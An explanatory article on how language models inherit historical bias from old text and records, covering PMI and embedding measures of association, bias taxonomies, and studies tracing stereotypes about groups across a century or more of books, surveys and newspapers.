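# Historical bias in AI outputs: how old patterns in web text and institutional records reappear in models, and how to anticipate them

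## How a model can inherit bias from old text and records

Historical bias in AI outputs occurs when an AI system's writing or decisions repeat patterns that people put into text and records before anyone built the system. A chatbot asked for a story about a nurse may write "she" throughout, even though the request didn't specify the nurse's sex. A program that ranks job applicants may score women lower because it learned from the ratings of managers who did so. In both cases the material containing the pattern is older than the model, so someone could in principle have read it first. Whether they could then have predicted the model's behavior is harder to say, and depends partly on how the model learns the pattern from the material.

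### What pre-training rewards

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, given the text so far. Developers build one in stages, and the first and longest is pre-training, which uses a very large body of text called a training corpus, much of it from the web. The model gives a probability to every possible next word in a passage, and a training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the word the author wrote more probable. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes the varied methods of modern AI in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as mostly ways of harnessing what this one process produces.

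Post-training follows pretraining and shapes how the model answers people. Developers give the model sample answers to imitate, pairs of answers in which one is marked as better, or tasks where it earns a reward if a program can confirm the result. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also distinguish a "mid-training" stage between the two. A stereotype can still enter late, for instance through the people who rate the answers, but by then the model has already learned how the corpus usually describes people.

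A language model is trained to predict the next word, and its score depends only on the probability it gave to the word that came next. It scores better if it learns that "butter" often follows "bread and". If the writers in the corpus mostly called nurses "she", it also scores better if it learns to expect that pronoun after "the nurse said that". The training objective scores an idiom, a rule of grammar, a true fact about the labour market and a slur in the same way. Yahia and colleagues conjecture that stereotypes are frequent co-occurrence patterns, and that models acquire them entirely through the same signal that teaches them the language.

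### Counting an association

Co-occurrence means two words appearing near each other, and it is easy to count over a whole corpus. Raw counts mislead, though, because common words turn up near everything. The usual correction is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which Church and Hanks, in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*, proposed in 1990 as a measure of word association. Psychologists had until then collected associations by asking people. One influential study had a few thousand subjects write down a word after each of 200 prompts. Church and Hanks replaced the subjects with newswire text and a formula:

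$$\text{PMI}(x, y) = \log_2 \frac{P(x, y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}$$

P(x) and P(y) are the shares of sentences that contain each word, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both. Church and Hanks instead counted within a window of five words and kept track of which word came first. If two words appear together as often as expected by chance, the ratio of P(x, y) to P(x)P(y) is 1 and the PMI is 0. Each additional point of PMI means the ratio has doubled.

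In an invented corpus of 1,000,000 sentences, "nurse" appears in 1,000 and "she" in 100,000. If the two words were unrelated, "she" would appear in about one in ten of the nurse sentences, or 100. It appears in 400, four times as many, so the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the pair is log₂(4) = 2. "He" appears in 200,000 sentences overall, so about 200 nurse sentences would contain it by chance. Only 100 do, which gives a PMI of log₂(1/2) = −1. The two scores differ by 3, and this difference is the association a model can learn.

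The gap can be read as a change in odds. Over the whole corpus, the odds of "she" against "he" are 1 to 2. Among sentences with "nurse", they are 4 to 1, which is 8 times as high, or 2 to the power of 3. How often people write about nurses doesn't affect this result, so one can compare a rare occupation with a common one.

We can also calculate how much the association helps a model predict pronouns. Suppose the 500 pronouns are in 500 separate sentences, and the model has only to choose between "she" and "he". Its penalty each time is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right word. A model that ignored "nurse" and used overall frequency would give "she" one third and "he" two thirds, for an average penalty of about 1.38 bits per pronoun. A model that had learned the 4-to-1 pattern would average about 0.72. Training pushes towards the lower penalty. The better model still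 gives "he" a probability of one in five, because putting all the probability on "she" would bring an enormous penalty in the other hundred sentences. Prediction by itself therefore rewards matching the record, not exaggerating it. If a finished model shows a stronger group difference than its data did (amplification), something other than the reward for accurate prediction must explain the excess.

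Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is a crude measure of bias. When "she" appears near "nurse", it may refer to the patient, and the count doesn't separate prejudice from the ordinary habits of English. In 44 million words of Associated Press copy from 1988, Church and Hanks found "man" shortly before "woman" 256 times and the reverse order 56 times. "Doctors" came before "nurses" 99 times and after it 10 times, while "bread" came before "butter" 15 times and after it once. They described the list as showing biases "ranging from sexism to syntax", and someone has to read the pairs to tell which kind each one shows.

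Word associations are also hard to measure for groups that old texts seldom mention, because the counts are small. Church and Hanks ignored pairs that occurred five times or fewer because the scores become unstable there. It is even harder to detect that writers avoided using two words together. Two words that each appear ten times per million words would occur together by chance about once in ten billion words, so a corpus of 44 million words can't show that they occur together less often than that. An archive may therefore give good evidence of which words writers associated with a rarely mentioned group, but almost none of which words they avoided using about it.

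### What makes a bias historical

A PMI gap of 3 describes a corpus, and calling it a bias takes a further judgement. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) describes historical bias as something that can occur without any error in sampling or measurement, because a model that has learned accurately from present or past conditions can still do harm. Its example is word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words, in which "nurse" ends up close to words for women and "engineer" close to words for men.

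*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019), an earlier version of the framework, considers whether an image search for "CEO" should return 5% women. That result would have matched the world in 2018, when women held 5% of the chief executive posts in the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies. Suresh and Guttag answer that the people affected should be among those who judge the harm, and that they may find a result harmful even when the data are perfectly accurate. Google had already raised the proportion of women in its results.

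For some tasks, a model should match the world as it is. For example, 5% was the correct estimate of the share of chief executives who were women. But a group's average does not determine the sex or competence of a particular person, so matching the world justifies an output less well when it concerns an individual. The justification is weaker still for old text. A corpus that mixes several decades of writing does not match any labour market that exists today, so a model can reproduce it accurately and still be wrong about the present.

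In 1996, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum divided bias in computer systems into three kinds. Preexisting bias comes from institutions and attitudes, technical bias comes from design constraints, and emergent bias appears once people use a system in circumstances its designers had not planned for. Suresh and Guttag suggest that what they call historical bias corresponds to preexisting bias when a dataset reflects a society's stereotypes. They divide the other kinds more finely, by the point at which each problem enters.

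Sampling can add *representation bias*, which occurs when the data contain too few examples of a group for the model to work well on it. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard image collection, came from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Classifiers trained on it were worse at recognising bridegrooms, for example, in pictures from Pakistan or India. *Measurement bias* occurs when the recorded quantity is a poor proxy for the one that matters. Police make more arrests where they patrol more, so arrest counts overstate offending in heavily patrolled neighbourhoods relative to others.

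Different sources of bias need different remedies. Suresh and Guttag imagine a medical researcher whose heart-attack detector misses more women than men. She adds records of women who had heart attacks, and the detector improves. Her colleague has a hiring model, trained on human ratings of candidates, that gives women lower scores than they deserve. He also adds more examples of women, but the model doesn't improve, because the new examples come with the same kind of ratings. Suresh and Guttag attribute this to the label, since a rating is only a proxy for ability. But the raters' prejudice existed before the dataset did, so the case could also count as historical bias, since the framework allows categories to overlap.

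Collecting more data doesn't fix historical bias, because the unwanted pattern belongs to the whole population, and a larger sample resembles that population more closely. In the invented corpus, ten million sentences from the same writers would leave the PMI gap at 3 and only make the estimate steadier. Suresh and Guttag point out that it might help to sample unrepresentatively on purpose, taking more of some cases and fewer of others until the data stop reflecting the pattern.

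Their other categories concern design and use. Developers may fit a single model to groups that need different ones (*aggregation bias*), choose a training objective that reduces accuracy on some cases (*learning bias*), or test the model on data that leave some people out (*evaluation bias*). An institution may also use the model for a purpose it was not built for (*deployment bias*), as when courts use a reoffending risk score to help set the length of a sentence. Learning bias is the most relevant to inheritance, because a model of limited size tends to keep information about the most frequent features and lose the rest, which is one way it could strengthen a common pattern and lose the exceptions.

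Bias in institutional records, the files an organisation keeps for its own purposes, can be historical bias or measurement bias depending on what the records are used to predict. An arrest log, for example, is a reasonably accurate record of arrests. A model that uses it to predict the next arrest may be accurate, but it will also carry forward whatever guided the police patrols, which is historical bias. If a court treats the same prediction as the chance that a person will commit a crime, the error is measurement bias, because arrests are a poor proxy for crime. Anyone who traces a failure to "biased data" therefore needs to say which kind they mean.

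### Portrayal and allocation

Suresh and Guttag divide the harms that can result into two kinds, following Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford and colleagues. Representational harm comes from how a system portrays a group, for example by stereotyping or stigmatising it. Allocative harm comes from how a system affects who gets things such as loans, job interviews or places on a course. The 2019 version of the framework gives the example of a search engine that shows advertisements about criminal records more often when someone searches for an African American name. This portrayal is a representational harm even if no lender ever sees the advertisements, and it also leads to allocative harm if lenders then turn down applicants with such names.

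Research has not covered representational and allocative harm evenly. In *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models*, Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2025) reviewed 106 papers on multilingual and non-English models, published up to the end of 2024, and every one examined only representational harm. They attribute this to a lack of labelled data in most languages, which leaves few predictive systems that allocate anything. For those languages, the surveyed work therefore shows what models write about people but hardly anything about how models choose between them. An unflattering portrayal does not necessarily lead to an unfavourable decision, because the task and the relevant post-training differ even if the underlying association is the same.

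### What a forecast has to name

A useful forecast of bias names the group, the direction of the difference, and the form or setting in which it will appear, so that developers can test it. The prediction that a model "will be biased about gender" is too vague to test. From the counts in the invented corpus, one might forecast that a model asked for a story about a nurse of unstated sex will write "she" far more often than "he". The same counts are much less useful for predicting which sex a model will favour when it screens applicants for a nursing post. It might favour women, because they usually hold the job, or men, if the old texts also link men to seniority.

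Some of the information needed to anticipate a biased output comes from the stereotype itself. Shejole and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Rethinking Research on Stereotypes*, insist on distinguishing stereotypes from bias and describe a stereotype by five elements: the target group, the relation, the attribute, the community that holds the belief, and the period in which it holds it. Community and period are easy to leave out. A belief common among American journalists in 1950 may not be one that French web users hold now, and a forecaster has to say which of the two the training corpus is likely to contain. But the five elements describe a belief among people, not the kind of request that will bring it out of a model. Imperatrice (2026), in *« Je suis avec un Algérien »*, reported that in August 2026 Google's Gemini could react very differently to the same query depending on the nationality mentioned.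 A useful warning about this would have had to name the group (Algerians), the reaction (a tone of alarm), and the kind of request (a personal remark typed to a chatbot).

No single kind of study traces bias all the way from old text to a model's decision, so the evidence below is ordered by study design. Word counts in books of known date can show what writers associated with a group, but not that any model learned those associations. A paired test, in which two inputs differ only in the group they mention or imply, can show that a model treats the groups differently, but the cause could be the corpus, the post-training or something in the wording of the test.

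## What a century of books and surveys shows about stereotypes

Most researchers who look for stereotypes in old text use word embeddings, which draw on all the contexts a word appears in, not just on how often it appears near another particular word.

### How an embedding scores an association

An embedding usually gives each word a list of 200 to 500 numbers. *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* (Durrheim, Schuld and colleagues, 2022) describes one common way to compute them. A small neural network learns to predict the next word, as in pre-training, but from only the few words before it. After millions of sentences, words that could fill the same gap have similar numbers, so "immigrants" and "refugees" end up close together. Synonyms can end up close even if no writer ever used them in the same sentence, a link that PMI would miss.

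The individual numbers have no meaning that a person could read off, so researchers compare whole lists. They treat each list as an arrow and take the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

$$\cos(\vec{u}, \vec{v}) = \frac{\vec{u} \cdot \vec{v}}{\|\vec{u}\| \, \|\vec{v}\|}$$

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists, and the bottom is the product of the two arrows' lengths. Arrows that point the same way score 1, arrows at right angles score 0, and arrows that point in opposite directions score −1.

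Suppose each word had only two numbers, with "nurse" at (0.6, 0.8), "she" at (0.8, 0.6) and "he" at (1, 0). All three arrows have length 1. The cosine of "nurse" with "she" is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, and with "he" it is 0.6, so "nurse" leans towards "she" by 0.36. If "engineer" is at (0.96, 0.28), its cosines are about 0.94 with "she" and 0.96 with "he", so it is close to both pronouns and leans towards "he" by only 0.02.

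Many words have several meanings, so a comparison between two single words is noisy. Researchers therefore use a set of words for each idea. The association of a word *w* with set *A* rather than set *B* is the difference between two averages:

$$s(w, A, B) = \text{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(\vec{w}, \vec{a}) - \text{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(\vec{w}, \vec{b})$$

### The first match with human biases

The best-known demonstration that embeddings carry human biases is *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017), which adapted a psychological test, the Implicit Association Test, to an embedding. The test measures how fast people pair two concepts. Most people, for example, pair flowers with pleasant words faster than they pair insects with them. Caliskan and colleagues kept the psychologists' word lists but replaced reaction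 time with cosine similarity. They used a ready-made embedding computed from about 840 billion words of web text.

Each test compares two sets of target words, *X* and *Y*, such as flowers and insects. The effect size is the gap between their average associations, divided by the standard deviation of the association over all the target words:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean}_{x \in X}\, s(x, A, B) - \text{mean}_{y \in Y}\, s(y, A, B)}{\text{std}_{w \in X \cup Y}\, s(w, A, B)}$$

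Psychologists conventionally call 0.8 a large effect. Half of the ten comparisons came out as follows:

| Target words | Attribute words | Effect in people | Effect in the embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers or insects | Pleasant or unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| European American or African American names | Pleasant or unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male or female names | Career or family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
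| Science or arts | Male or female terms | 1.47 | 1.24 |
| Young or old people's names | Pleasant or unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 |

The directions match in every row, but the sizes in the two columns are not comparable because the subjects were people in the human tests and words in the embedding test. The embedding averages over everyone who wrote the text, so it can't show how much the writers disagreed. Caliskan and colleagues also had to drop some of the African American names because they were too rare, even in a corpus of that size.

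Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) made a stronger claim in an earlier draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*. They argued that prejudice differs from other regularities in language only in its harmful consequences, so no algorithm could remove it without outside knowledge of the society. The published title omits "necessarily", which seems right because the tests show that particular bodies of web text carry these associations but don't establish whether every corpus must.

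A high score is also easy to misread because it only ranks two groups against each other. *ML-EAT* (2024) broke down the age result, an effect of 1.21, and found that both young and old names were closer to the pleasant words than to the unpleasant ones, with the young names more so. The score therefore doesn't support a forecast that a model will write about old people in unpleasant terms.

The same embedding also contained accurate information about employment. Caliskan and colleagues scored 50 occupations for their association with women, and the scores had a correlation of 0.90 with women's share of each occupation in the United States in 2015. A score for "nurse" therefore mixes information about who does the job with any beliefs writers hold about who should do it.

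### American text from the 1910s to the 1990s

If embeddings reflect the text they come from, embeddings of text from different decades should show stereotypes changing. In *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018) used nine embeddings, one per decade from the 1910s to the 1990s, computed from Google Books and the Corpus of Historical American English (COHA). They averaged the vectors of words for women, such as "she" and "female", did the same for words for men, and measured how much closer each occupation or adjective was to one average than to the other.

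The researchers checked the scores against US census data. In every decade, occupations with a larger share of women tended to be closer to the words for women. The fit was loose, and in the weakest decade women's share of an occupation accounted for only about 12% of the variation in its score. But the relationship stayed much the same over time, so a given score corresponded to roughly the same share of women in 1920 as in 1980. From the 1950s to the 1990s, the average score moved towards neutral as women entered more occupations.

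Even occupations with equal numbers of men and women were closer to the words for men in each decade. Garg and colleagues also compared a modern embedding, trained on Google News, with crowdworkers' ratings of how stereotypically male or female each job was. Where the embedding placed a job closer to women than its workforce would suggest, the crowdworkers tended to do the same. The correlation between these two departures from the census was 0.81. Someone who looked only at employment statistics would therefore miss part of what a model could learn from such text.

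Associations between adjectives and gender can't be checked against a census. The adjectives closest to women in the 1910 embedding included "charming", "placid" and "delicate". In 1990 they included "maternal", "caring" and "emotional". The largest change from one decade to the next came between the 1960s and the 1970s, at the height of the women's movement. Words for competence, such as "logical" and "intelligent", slowly became more associated with women after 1960, and at that rate would have become gender-neutral shortly after 2020. Words for physical appearance showed no significant trend over the same period.

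Single words are weaker evidence. "Hysterical" was among the five adjectives closest to women in 1920 but had fallen out of the top hundred by 1990, which fits its decline as a medical label for women. Yet in the Google News embedding, "hysterical" was closer to women than "emotional". For this reason, Garg and colleagues warn readers not to dwell on individual rankings.

For Asian Americans, the study compared 20 surnames, most of them Chinese, with surnames common among white Americans. In 1910 the adjectives closest to the Asian names included "barbaric", "monstrous", "hateful" and "cruel". By 1990 they included "inhibited", "passive", "complacent" and "sensitive", several of which fit the later stereotype of a quiet model minority. The sharpest changes came in the 1960s, when a new law increased Asian immigration, and in the 1980s, when a second generation was growing up. The timing suggests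 a link with immigration, but the study can't show that immigration caused the change in wording.

Garg and colleagues left Black Americans out of their analysis because they identified groups by surname, and Black and white Americans share too many surnames for that method to distinguish them. The omission is not evidence of how much stereotyped writing about Black Americans the books contain.

### Two centuries of changing words

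Charlesworth, Caliskan and Banaji (2022), in *Historical representations of social groups across 200 years of word embeddings*, covered more groups and a longer period. They used word embeddings trained on about 850 billion words of English-language Google Books, with a separate set for each decade from 1800 to 1999. For 14 groups, including Black, Irish, old, fat and poor people, they ranked about 600 traits by how much closer each was to the group than to a contrasting group. They used these rankings to identify each group's traits, because choosing the traits in advance would have limited what they could find. They also had ratings of how negative or positive each trait is, on a scale from −4 to +4.

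The top traits changed quickly. On average, only about a third of a group's ten strongest traits in one decade were still in its top ten in the next. For Black people, the 1800 list included "helpless" and "rebellious", the 1950 list "untidy" and "sluggish", and the 1990 list "greedy" and "egotistical". The average positivity of the top ten changed much less. Nine of the 14 groups showed no significant trend over 200 years. The traits for four groups (fat, Native American, Asian and young people) became less positive. Those for poor people became somewhat less negative, though "helpless" was their top trait in every decade.

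The lack of a significant trend does not prove that nothing changed, since each trend rests on 20 points and each point on ten words. The ratings also came from modern raters, who may judge a word differently from readers in 1820. Still, no group's average moved from clearly negative to positive, even over such a long period.

Someone trying to anticipate bias from the 1850 books alone would have predicted fairly well which groups would attract insults in 1950, but guessed badly at the particular insults. Fat people are the clearest exception. In the early decades the traits most closely associated with them included "merry", "brave" and "generous", but by 1990 they included "antisocial", "dependent" and "inept".

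Top-ten lists also make groups look more different than they are in the text, because the method selects the traits that separate them. Across the full list of traits, the associations for men and women correlated at 0.74 in 1800 and 0.94 in 1990. For white and Black people, the correlation rose from 0.60 to 0.73. The gaps in cosine similarity behind the lists can be small. For example, "able" scored 0.04 with men and −0.02 with women, while "kind" scored 0.01 with both.

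The lists of traits for Asian people depend heavily on the choice of words. For 1990, the ten adjectives that Garg and colleagues found have none in common with the ten that Charlesworth and colleagues found. Garg and colleagues used surnames, while Charlesworth and colleagues used names for the group itself, and the two teams started from different lists of traits. In the Charlesworth results for 1990, seven of the ten traits for Asian people, including "suave", "gullible" and "glum", also appear in the ten for Native Americans. Charlesworth and colleagues suggest that such overlaps may reflect a habit of disparaging different outsiders in the same terms. The words may instead be uncommon ones with unreliable vectors. In either case, the average tone of a list is better evidence than any single word on it.

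Changes in word meaning also make the results harder to interpret. An embedding has one vector for "black", covering both the colour and the people. "Patient" became a top trait for fat people in the twentieth century. Charlesworth and colleagues think it probably refers to people under medical treatment, but it would be scored as positive in the modern ratings. They found that changes in word meaning did not fully explain the changes in association. Still, a growing medical literature could alter a group's "traits" without any writer changing their opinion of the group.

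The mix of books matters for the same reason. Google Books holds an estimated 4% to 6% of all books ever published, and its balance of fiction and non-fiction is uneven. Charlesworth and colleagues repeated their analyses on COHA, which balances genres, and got similar results overall. The growing resemblance between contrasting groups was less consistent in COHA, so part of it may come from changes in what Google Books contains. According to Kellogg Insight's *How have social stereotypes changed over the last century*, a later project by Charlesworth covers 115 years and adds the archive of *The New York Times* and a large collection of web pages.

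### What Princeton students would say

Survey results seem more encouraging. In 1933 the psychologists Katz and Braly asked Princeton undergraduates to choose, from a list of 84 traits, the five they most associated with each of ten ethnic and national groups. Other researchers repeated the exercise with later students in studies published in 1951 and 1969, and the three studies became known as the Princeton Trilogy. A fourth, published in 2012, used answers from 2000 to 2007. Researchers have since used adjectives from these studies to test how chat models respond to dialect.

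In 1933, 84% of the Princeton students chose "superstitious" for African Americans and 75% chose "lazy". From 2000 to 2007, the figures were 3% and 11%. If these numbers measured belief directly, two of the most widely shared stereotypes of the 1930s had almost disappeared among the students. The average tone of the books, however, changed little.

But the surveys recorded only what students were willing to write down for a researcher. Participants in the later studies were reluctant to report any stereotypes, especially negative ones. Some of the decline must therefore be due to students being less candid, and the percentages alone can't show how much. The students were also a narrow group who didn't represent the American public.

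Books, by contrast, make attitudes look more stable than they are in the population, because books take time to write and print, publishers reissue old ones, and a history published in 1980 may describe how people in 1800 saw women. Most authors also came from a select class. If surveys exaggerate the change and books hide some of it, the real change in people's beliefs probably lies between the two.

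However, books are more relevant than surveys for predicting a language model's behaviour, even where they are a worse guide to public opinion. A model trained on a reprinted book learns from its text regardless of what readers now believe. A fall from 75% to 11% in a survey is therefore no reason to expect a similar fall in what a model learns.

The surveys and the books do match on some details. Garg and colleagues compared the traits that Princeton students had assigned to Chinese people with the embeddings. Between 1933 and 1969, the change in how many students chose a trait accounted for 47% of the variation in how much that trait's association with Chinese people changed in the text. The comparison covers only which traits rose or fell relative to others, so the average tone could have stayed stable as one unflattering word replaced another.

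Some changes in the surveys were milder. Between the 1930s and the 1960s, "efficient" replaced "stolid" as a description of Germans, and "conservative" replaced "conventional" for the English. The students had only 84 traits to choose from, so they may have had few ways to express a real change of mind.

### Evidence from Japan, France and the Caribbean

Most of this work uses English text, much of it American. Japan offers a useful comparison because the law changed abruptly there. Women first voted in 1946, and the 1947 constitution guaranteed equality of the sexes. In *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar–Postwar Transition*, Sakai, Kwak and colleagues (2025) used Japanese books and magazines to build an embedding for each year from 1900, and measured how strongly words for home, work and politics were associated with women. Before the war, words for work and politics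 were becoming less associated with women, but this trend reversed around 1945. Words for the home remained strongly associated with women for the whole century.

As in the United States, the text changed most in the areas where women's public roles changed most. Across 18 occupations, association with women correlated positively but weakly (0.364) with women's actual share of the jobs. The date of the reversal is somewhat uncertain, because some of the change around 1945 could come from a change in what was printed or what survived in the collection. The collection holds only works whose copyright has expired. Its volume drops sharply in 1945, after wartime disruption and under the censorship of the Allied Occupation, and declines again from about 1970.

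In France, writing about Jews changed without any large change in the Jewish population itself. Levis Sullam, Minello and colleagues (2022), in *Representation of Jews and Anti-Jewish Bias in 19th Century French Public Discourse*, collected 54,403 books and 245,188 issues of periodicals from 1789 to 1914 that contained words related to Jews. They compared the 500 words closest to *juif* and *juifs* in successive periods. One peak of change came as a political antisemitic movement formed, from the mid-1880s to the Dreyfus affair, in which the army convicted a Jewish officer of treason he had not committed. Historians would have expected that peak, but the comparison also showed change around the 1848 revolution and in the 1860s, which they had studied less.

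Garg and colleagues could connect changes in the image of Asian Americans to immigration, but population change can't explain the French case, because France's Jewish population stayed at roughly 40,000 for most of the century. Newspapers and political campaigns are the likelier cause. The measure records how far the neighbouring words moved, not whether they became more hostile, so the historians still had to read the documents.

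In *Measuring Intersectional Biases in Historical Documents*, Borenstein, Stańczak and colleagues (2023) studied about 13,000 files of colonial Caribbean newspapers, mostly from 1770 to 1870. Scanning software had introduced errors, such as reading the old long *s* as an *f*. The researchers used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often words occur together than chance would predict, to see which words were associated with men and women, white and non-white. In these newspapers, which hardly mentioned non-white people, the familiar contrasts between men and women appeared only for white people.

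A stereotype of "women" drawn from these newspapers is largely a stereotype of white women. The software identified 601,468 people and groups of people, but could classify only 1,548 of them (about one in 390) as non-white women. The newspapers named non-white people less often, and Borenstein and colleagues knew of no list of common non-white names from the period, so their embedding tests compared African and Caribbean countries with European ones instead. The missing contrast for non-white people may reflect a real difference in how colonial writers described them, but such small numbers would also make an ordinary contrast hard to detect.

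A similar imbalance appears in modern web text, although its size depends on the method. Charlesworth, Ghate and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting intersectional stereotypes from embeddings*, sorted 100 traits by whether each was closer to men or women and to Black or white people. In an embedding built from 840 billion words of web text, this test assigned 59% of the traits to white men and 5% to Black women. One version of the test using BERT, a language model that represents a word differently depending on the sentence, assigned 61% to white women, 26% to white men and 6% to Black women.

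## Why the same groups and traits keep returning

In the studies of old books, the words associated with a group changed faster than their tone. The reason matters for predicting a model's output. If a stereotype lasts only because old books stay in circulation, newer text should gradually dilute it. But if people keep reproducing the stereotype, newer text will contain it too, possibly in words nobody thought to test for.

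### Fifty-eight groups over one century

The broadest evidence comes from *Mechanisms upholding the persistence of stigma across 100 years of historical text* (Charlesworth and Hatzenbuehler, 2024), which followed 58 stigmatised groups through English-language books. *Conceptualizing Stigma* (Link and Phelan, 2001) defines stigma as labelling, stereotyping, separation, loss of status and discrimination occurring together where one side exercises power over the other. This is broader than racial prejudice, so the 58 groups include smokers, wheelchair users, the unemployed and people with cancer as well as Black, Jewish and Muslim people.

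As in the 200-year study, Charlesworth and Hatzenbuehler measured the average tone of each group's ten closest traits in Google Books, in each decade from 1900 to 2000. But they scored each trait by its closeness to plainly good and bad words in the same decade's books, so they didn't need modern raters to judge the vocabulary of 1900.

The average tone across all 58 groups became slightly more negative, with a slope of −0.0030 (95% interval −0.0042 to −0.0017). The interval excludes zero, but Charlesworth and Hatzenbuehler treat the drift as negligible because it lies within a tenth of a standard deviation of zero. The slope is evidently per decade, since at a yearly rate some groups would have fallen far off the scale. Their threshold is therefore generous, because the average could drop by a full standard deviation over the century and still count as stable. The actual drop was about 0.03.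 For comparison, homeless people, one of the more negatively described groups, scored −0.10 in 1900.

The flat average also combines two sets of groups. Tone showed no reliable trend in 33 groups, whose slopes average about −0.0004, but it changed in the other 25, whose slopes average about −0.0065.

### The same group, insulted in new words

Charlesworth and Hatzenbuehler attribute the stability of the 33 groups to "reproducibility", meaning that writers keep renewing the negativity towards the same target. For 13 of these groups, even the words used to describe them hardly changed. For mute people, "silent", "listless" and "dull" were among the top traits in both 1900 and 2000.

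In another 10 groups the words changed but their general meaning did not. The study measured meaning by how much warmth (friendliness) and competence (ability) a trait conveys. The traits for Black people in 1900 included "coarse", "reckless" and "irresponsible", and in 2000 they included "sloppy", "belligerent" and "thoughtless". In the remaining 10 groups the meaning shifted too, but the tone stayed negative. The traits for criminals, for example, became somewhat warmer on average as "vindictive" and "heartless" gave way to "incompetent" and "unethical".

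Some of the new words look unreliable, though. "Spiteful" was a top-ten trait for 7 of the 58 groups in 1900 and for 25 of them in 2000, among them blind, short, Latino and homeless people. It is hard to believe that writers came to see so many unrelated groups as spiteful. Embeddings place uncommon words less reliably, so this word may have moved towards many group names at once for reasons unrelated to anyone's opinion. Charlesworth and Hatzenbuehler got the same overall result from the genre-balanced COHA and from shorter lists of group names, which makes the average more trustworthy but doesn't confirm the result for any particular trait.

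### Does negativity move from one group to another?

Their other mechanism is replacement, in which hostility shifts from one group to another while the total stays the same. They illustrate it with a study by Fouka, Mazumder and Tabellini of the Great Migration, the movement of Black Americans from the South to northern cities. Between 1915 and 1930, hostility towards the Black newcomers grew in those cities, while hostility towards European immigrants fell.

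The evidence from the book data is much weaker. Charlesworth and Hatzenbuehler classified a group as a case of replacement whenever its tone had changed, reasoning that negativity can't move between groups unless some group's tone changes. But a group's tone can also change without any transfer. They then looked for signs of a transfer between groups with similar meanings and found one candidate, asexual people. For 19 of the 25 changing groups, similarity of meaning didn't predict which groups changed together. They take this to suggest a transfer by some other route, such as between groups living in the same places, but the study doesn't identify which group the negativity came from.

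The direction of the changes is a bigger problem for the idea of a transfer. Negativity would have to fall for one group as it rose for another, but it rose for all 25 groups and did not reliably fall for any of the 58. Asexual people are the only candidate for a transfer, and the groups they supposedly took over negativity from, such as atheists and infertile people, had slopes indistinguishable from zero.

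The remaining five groups that changed showed what the study calls generalisation, where similar groups become more negative together. Charlesworth and Hatzenbuehler also classify this as replacement, although they acknowledge that it would change the total rather than keep it constant.

The choice of groups may explain why no group improved. The 58 come from another researcher's 2018 list of stigmatised identities, which would be unlikely to include a group that people despised in 1900 but had accepted by 2000. The European immigrants in the Great Migration example, for instance, are not among the 58 as a separate group. The study could easily have missed groups that lost their stigma, so replacement remains plausible but unproven.

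Some of the steepest changes don't reflect changes in attitude. The largest decline (−0.0132) is for people with HIV, whose top traits in 1900 were words like "spiritual", "ethical" and "artistic". Doctors didn't identify the virus until the 1980s, so nobody in 1900 could have held a view of people with it. The slope must reflect a change in what the search words meant. Charlesworth and Hatzenbuehler controlled for such shifts in the groups where they had the data, and the overall average stayed flat, but slopes like the one for HIV are still unusable.

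### Stigma as a tool

Hostility might keep reappearing in new words because it is useful to somebody. *Stigma and prejudice* (Phelan, Link and Dovidio, 2008) compares 18 conceptual models of stigma and prejudice and identifies three uses: keeping people down (exploitation), keeping people in (enforcing norms) and keeping people away (avoiding disease).

Hatzenbuehler, Phelan and Link (2013), in *Stigma as a Fundamental Cause of Population Health Inequalities*, add that when a law or campaign blocks one method of stigmatising people, those with the power to stigmatise can use another or invent a new one. In the United States, Jim Crow laws, which enforced segregation, and the terror of the Ku Klux Klan replaced slavery as means of maintaining white privilege. As those lost force, more covert kinds of racism emerged. The treatment of people with severe mental illness is a less obvious case.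 Reformers proposed the asylums of the nineteenth century as a kindness, but the asylums cut patients off from everyone else. After the asylums closed, clusters of cheap hotels and group homes isolated people in much the same way.

This account fits reproducibility well, because the vocabulary can change freely while the motive stays the same. But the fit is not an independent test, because Charlesworth and Hatzenbuehler built their framework on this theory. The reasoning can also easily become circular, with a motive used to explain a lasting stigma and the stigma then cited as evidence of the motive. A fair test would measure separately who gains from a stigma, and check whether the tone of writing improves once those people stop gaining. The 58-group study has no such measure. Exploitation is also a strained explanation for the stigma against short people and unattractive people, who are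 among the 13 groups whose descriptions changed least.

### Rivals, status and jobs

The stereotype content model explains the recurring traits by two judgements that people make about any group. As Shejole and Bhattacharyya summarise it, a group that seems to compete with one's own comes across as cold, and a group with low status comes across as incompetent. Four combinations follow:

| | Seen as competent | Seen as incompetent |
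|---|---|---|
| **Seen as warm** | Admiration (one's own group) | Pity (old or disabled people) |
| **Seen as cold** | Envy (high-status outsiders) | Contempt (heavily stigmatised groups) |

On this view, the same traits return because there are few positions of warmth and competence a group can hold, and many words can express each one. "Lazy" and "helpless" can both express low competence, so one can replace the other without changing a group's position. The book data partly support this, since 23 of the 33 stable groups kept their level of warmth or competence as well as their tone. But the study did not measure how much each group competed with others or what status it had, so it can't show that competition and status caused the stereotypes.

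Individual groups are hard to classify. The traits for disabled people in 2000 included "helpless", "incompetent" and "inept", as pity would predict, but also "abusive", which doesn't fit the warmth attributed to pitied groups. The books may have been discussing abuse that disabled people suffered. An embedding reflects which words appear in similar contexts, so it can link a group to "abusive" even when its members were the victims.

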